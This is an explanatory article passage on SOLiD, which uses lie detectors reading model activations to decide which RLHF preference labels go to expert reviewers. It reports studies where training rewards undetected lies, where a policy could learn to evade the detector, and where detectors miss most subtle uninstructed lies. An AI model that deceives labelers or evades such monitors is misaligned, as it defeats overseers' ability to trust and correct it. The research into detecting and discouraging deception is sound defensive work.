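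The table compares the two methods for 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies. In each row, random checks use as many high-cost labels as SOLiD does. A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, so an average reward above 1 for lying encourages it.

| Deceptive answers | Lies used to train the detector | False positive rate | High-cost labels | Average reward for a lie, random checks | Average reward for a lie, SOLiD |
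|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | 0.98 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | 1.55 | −0.4 |

The scenarios and label counts come from Cundy and Gleave. The rewards for random checks follow from their formula, although the values printed in the paper are different (−0.29, 0.24 and 1.475). With either set of values, SOLiD has a clear advantage only in the third row. In the first row, high-cost labelers see almost half of all answers, so random checks would also be enough to discourage lying.

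The third row also shows that a less accurate detector can be the better purchase. Training the detector on 300 lies instead of 3,000 raises its false positive rate from 1% to 5% but cuts the number of expensive labels by more than half.

This comparison assumes that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector. Random checks don't carry that risk, because an answer's content doesn't affect whether someone checks it.

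### What happens in larger models

Larger models' activations separate truth from lies more clearly, but their reward models are also better at learning what low-cost labelers prefer, so SOLiD could have worked better or worse in them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

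With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The downward trend was statistically robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The trend was noisier for Qwen, but still significant when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The researchers ran few experiments on the largest model, so the 14% figure is less certain than the general trend.

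These figures exclude lies that the detector flags, so they understate how often the models lied. They also aren't evidence that oversight itself becomes more effective as models get larger, because larger models were more honest to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers to around 80% of prompts, partly because they made up details, while the largest did so for less than 20%.

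Hollinsworth and colleagues analyzed how the final rate of undetected deception related to how deceptive the reference model was and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest answers. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, neither factor was clearly more important. They conclude that the greater honesty of larger reference models offset the reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies. The analysis is observational, so a third factor linked to size could explain part of the result.

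Large models still needed a good detector. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own answers, with a detector that caught 60% of lies. The trained model gave deceptive answers to 78% of the test prompts.

The follow-up study extends the first but isn't an independent replication, because Cundy and Gleave co-wrote it and both studies come from FAR.AI.

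### Rejecting flagged answers without review

A developer can save more by treating every flagged answer as a lie. This version, called SOLiD-Defer, needs expensive labelers only to train the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's main setup, it would avoid 48,600 expert reviews.

The two versions differ only when the detector flags an honest answer. An expert would clear it, while SOLiD-Defer gives it the same reward of −1 as a detected lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, both led to undetected deception in roughly 10% to 20% of answers. The results were noisier with weaker detectors.

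Evidence is mixed on whether many false positives increase deception. In early tests by Cundy and Gleave, deception under SOLiD-Defer rose again at true positive rates above 90%, where the detector also flagged more honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase, even with a detector that flagged about half of honest answers. However, they warn in their summary that the two versions perform alike only when false positives are rare.

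SOLiD-Defer might tolerate false positives partly because many of them produce random label errors. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, they get the same reward and the label is random. But false positives could also be biased. For example, if the detector mostly flagged honest answers that admit a mistake, SOLiD-Defer would teach the model not to admit mistakes.

### What mismatched detector data costs

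A developer may not have labeled lies from the task the model will be trained on, and a detector trained on other data can wrongly flag many more honest answers as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues labeled DolusChat with several detectors, each trained on DolusChat itself, on MASK (the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues), or on simple true and false statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy."

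The table applies the resulting false positive rates to a hypothetical 100,000 answers, 2% of them deceptive. Each detector catches 90% of the lies, and each expert review costs $20, which pays for about 12 minutes of an expert's time.

| Model and detector data | False positive rate | Answers to review | Bill | Reviews that find a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, matched | 0.3% | 2,094 | $42,000 | 86% |
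| Qwen, matched | 1.9% | 3,662 | $73,000 | 49% |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 5,426 | $109,000 | 33% |
| Llama, simple statements | 14% | 15,520 | $310,000 | 12% |
| Qwen, MASK | 43% | 43,940 | $879,000 | 4% |
| No detector, review everything | | 100,000 | $2,000,000 | 2% |

In the first row, for example, the labeler reviews 1,800 of the 2,000 lies and 0.3% of the 98,000 honest answers. Every detector in the table misses 200 lies, so the higher bills come entirely from reviewing more honest answers. Qwen's false positive rate with MASK data reached 67% in some tests, which would raise the bill to about $1.35 million.

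Even the most expensive detector in the table costs less than half as much as reviewing every answer, but these figures exclude the cost of training it. If 2% of answers are deceptive, finding 300 lies by random checks takes 15,000 reviews and costs $300,000. Finding 3,000 would cost $3 million, more than reviewing all 100,000 answers.

Developers can get lies more cheaply by writing them or by instructing a model to lie, but those lies may not resemble the ones they want to catch. It also matters which model wrote the training answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on answers from other AI models, then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. When set to catch a large share of the lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The researchers recommend spending on varied, representative training data for the detector before scaling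 up.

### Lies that the detector misses

The detectors did much worse on lies that the models told without being instructed to. To get deceptive answers from the models themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually added an instruction to deceive the user. The detectors separated these instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but when the models lied without the instruction, they flagged only 9% of the lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model.

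A detector this weak wouldn't discourage lying. At a true positive rate of 9%, a lie earns an average reward of 1.73, well above the reward for the truth, so even a policy that couldn't predict which answers the detector would flag would do best by lying. The developer might not notice the problem from the labeling bill. If the matched Llama detector caught only 2% of the 2,000 lies in the cost example, experts would review 334 answers for about $6,700, and low-cost labelers would see the other 1,960 lies.

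Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. An AI judge had classified the answers as lies, and some may not deserve the label. The test also covered only 271 such answers from the smaller model and 122 from the larger one. Still, the result fits that of Wen and colleagues, whose probe did little better than chance on answers that misled people even though the model hadn't been told to mislead. Preference training also rewards deception without instructing the model to deceive, so uninstructed lies are probably the better guide to how SOLiD would perform in practice.

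DolusChat is easier than ordinary preference data in other ways. Every pair contains one truthful and one deceptive answer, whereas the answers in an ordinary pair are often both honest or both wrong. The simulated labelers follow a fixed rule, while real ones vary in skill and attention. Neither study tested reasoning models.

The lies in DolusChat are also easy to spot for anyone who can see the background facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that an AI monitor reading the text would outperform their detector on this dataset. A detector that reads activations would be more useful when the text contains no evidence of the lie, but neither study tested it on such cases.

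### Routing by difficulty instead

Other methods send expensive labelers the comparisons that seem hard to label, whether or not anyone suspects deception. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) describes a system that predicts which comparisons would benefit most from human labels and leaves the rest to an AI labeler. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to find comparisons that an AI labeler probably got wrong, and people then correct the labels. For fact-checking, Jain and colleagues similarly sent people only the sentences their AI system was unsure about.

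Routing by difficulty doesn't require examples of lies or access to the model's activations. But it depends on signs that a labeler may be wrong, such as low confidence, and a convincing lie may not produce those signs. A lie detector depends on the model representing its answer as false, so it can't catch honest mistakes. The table shows which false answers each method could catch if it worked as intended.

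| | Low-cost labelers are unsure | Low-cost labelers are confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents its answer as false | Either method | Lie detector |
| The model represents its answer as true | Routing by difficulty | Neither |

The two methods could therefore complement each other in principle. A fabricated statistic that impresses every labeler belongs in the upper right, where only a lie detector would help. An obscure medical claim that the model has learned incorrectly and that puzzles labelers belongs in the lower left.

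The myth about the Great Wall belongs in the lower right if the model has learned it as true and labelers remember it from school. Experts can still find such errors by checking random answers. If 1% of 100,000 answers repeat a myth that both the model and the labelers believe, experts reviewing 1,000 random answers at $20 each would find about ten examples for $20,000. Ten examples are enough to reveal the problem, but not to correct the other 990 answers.
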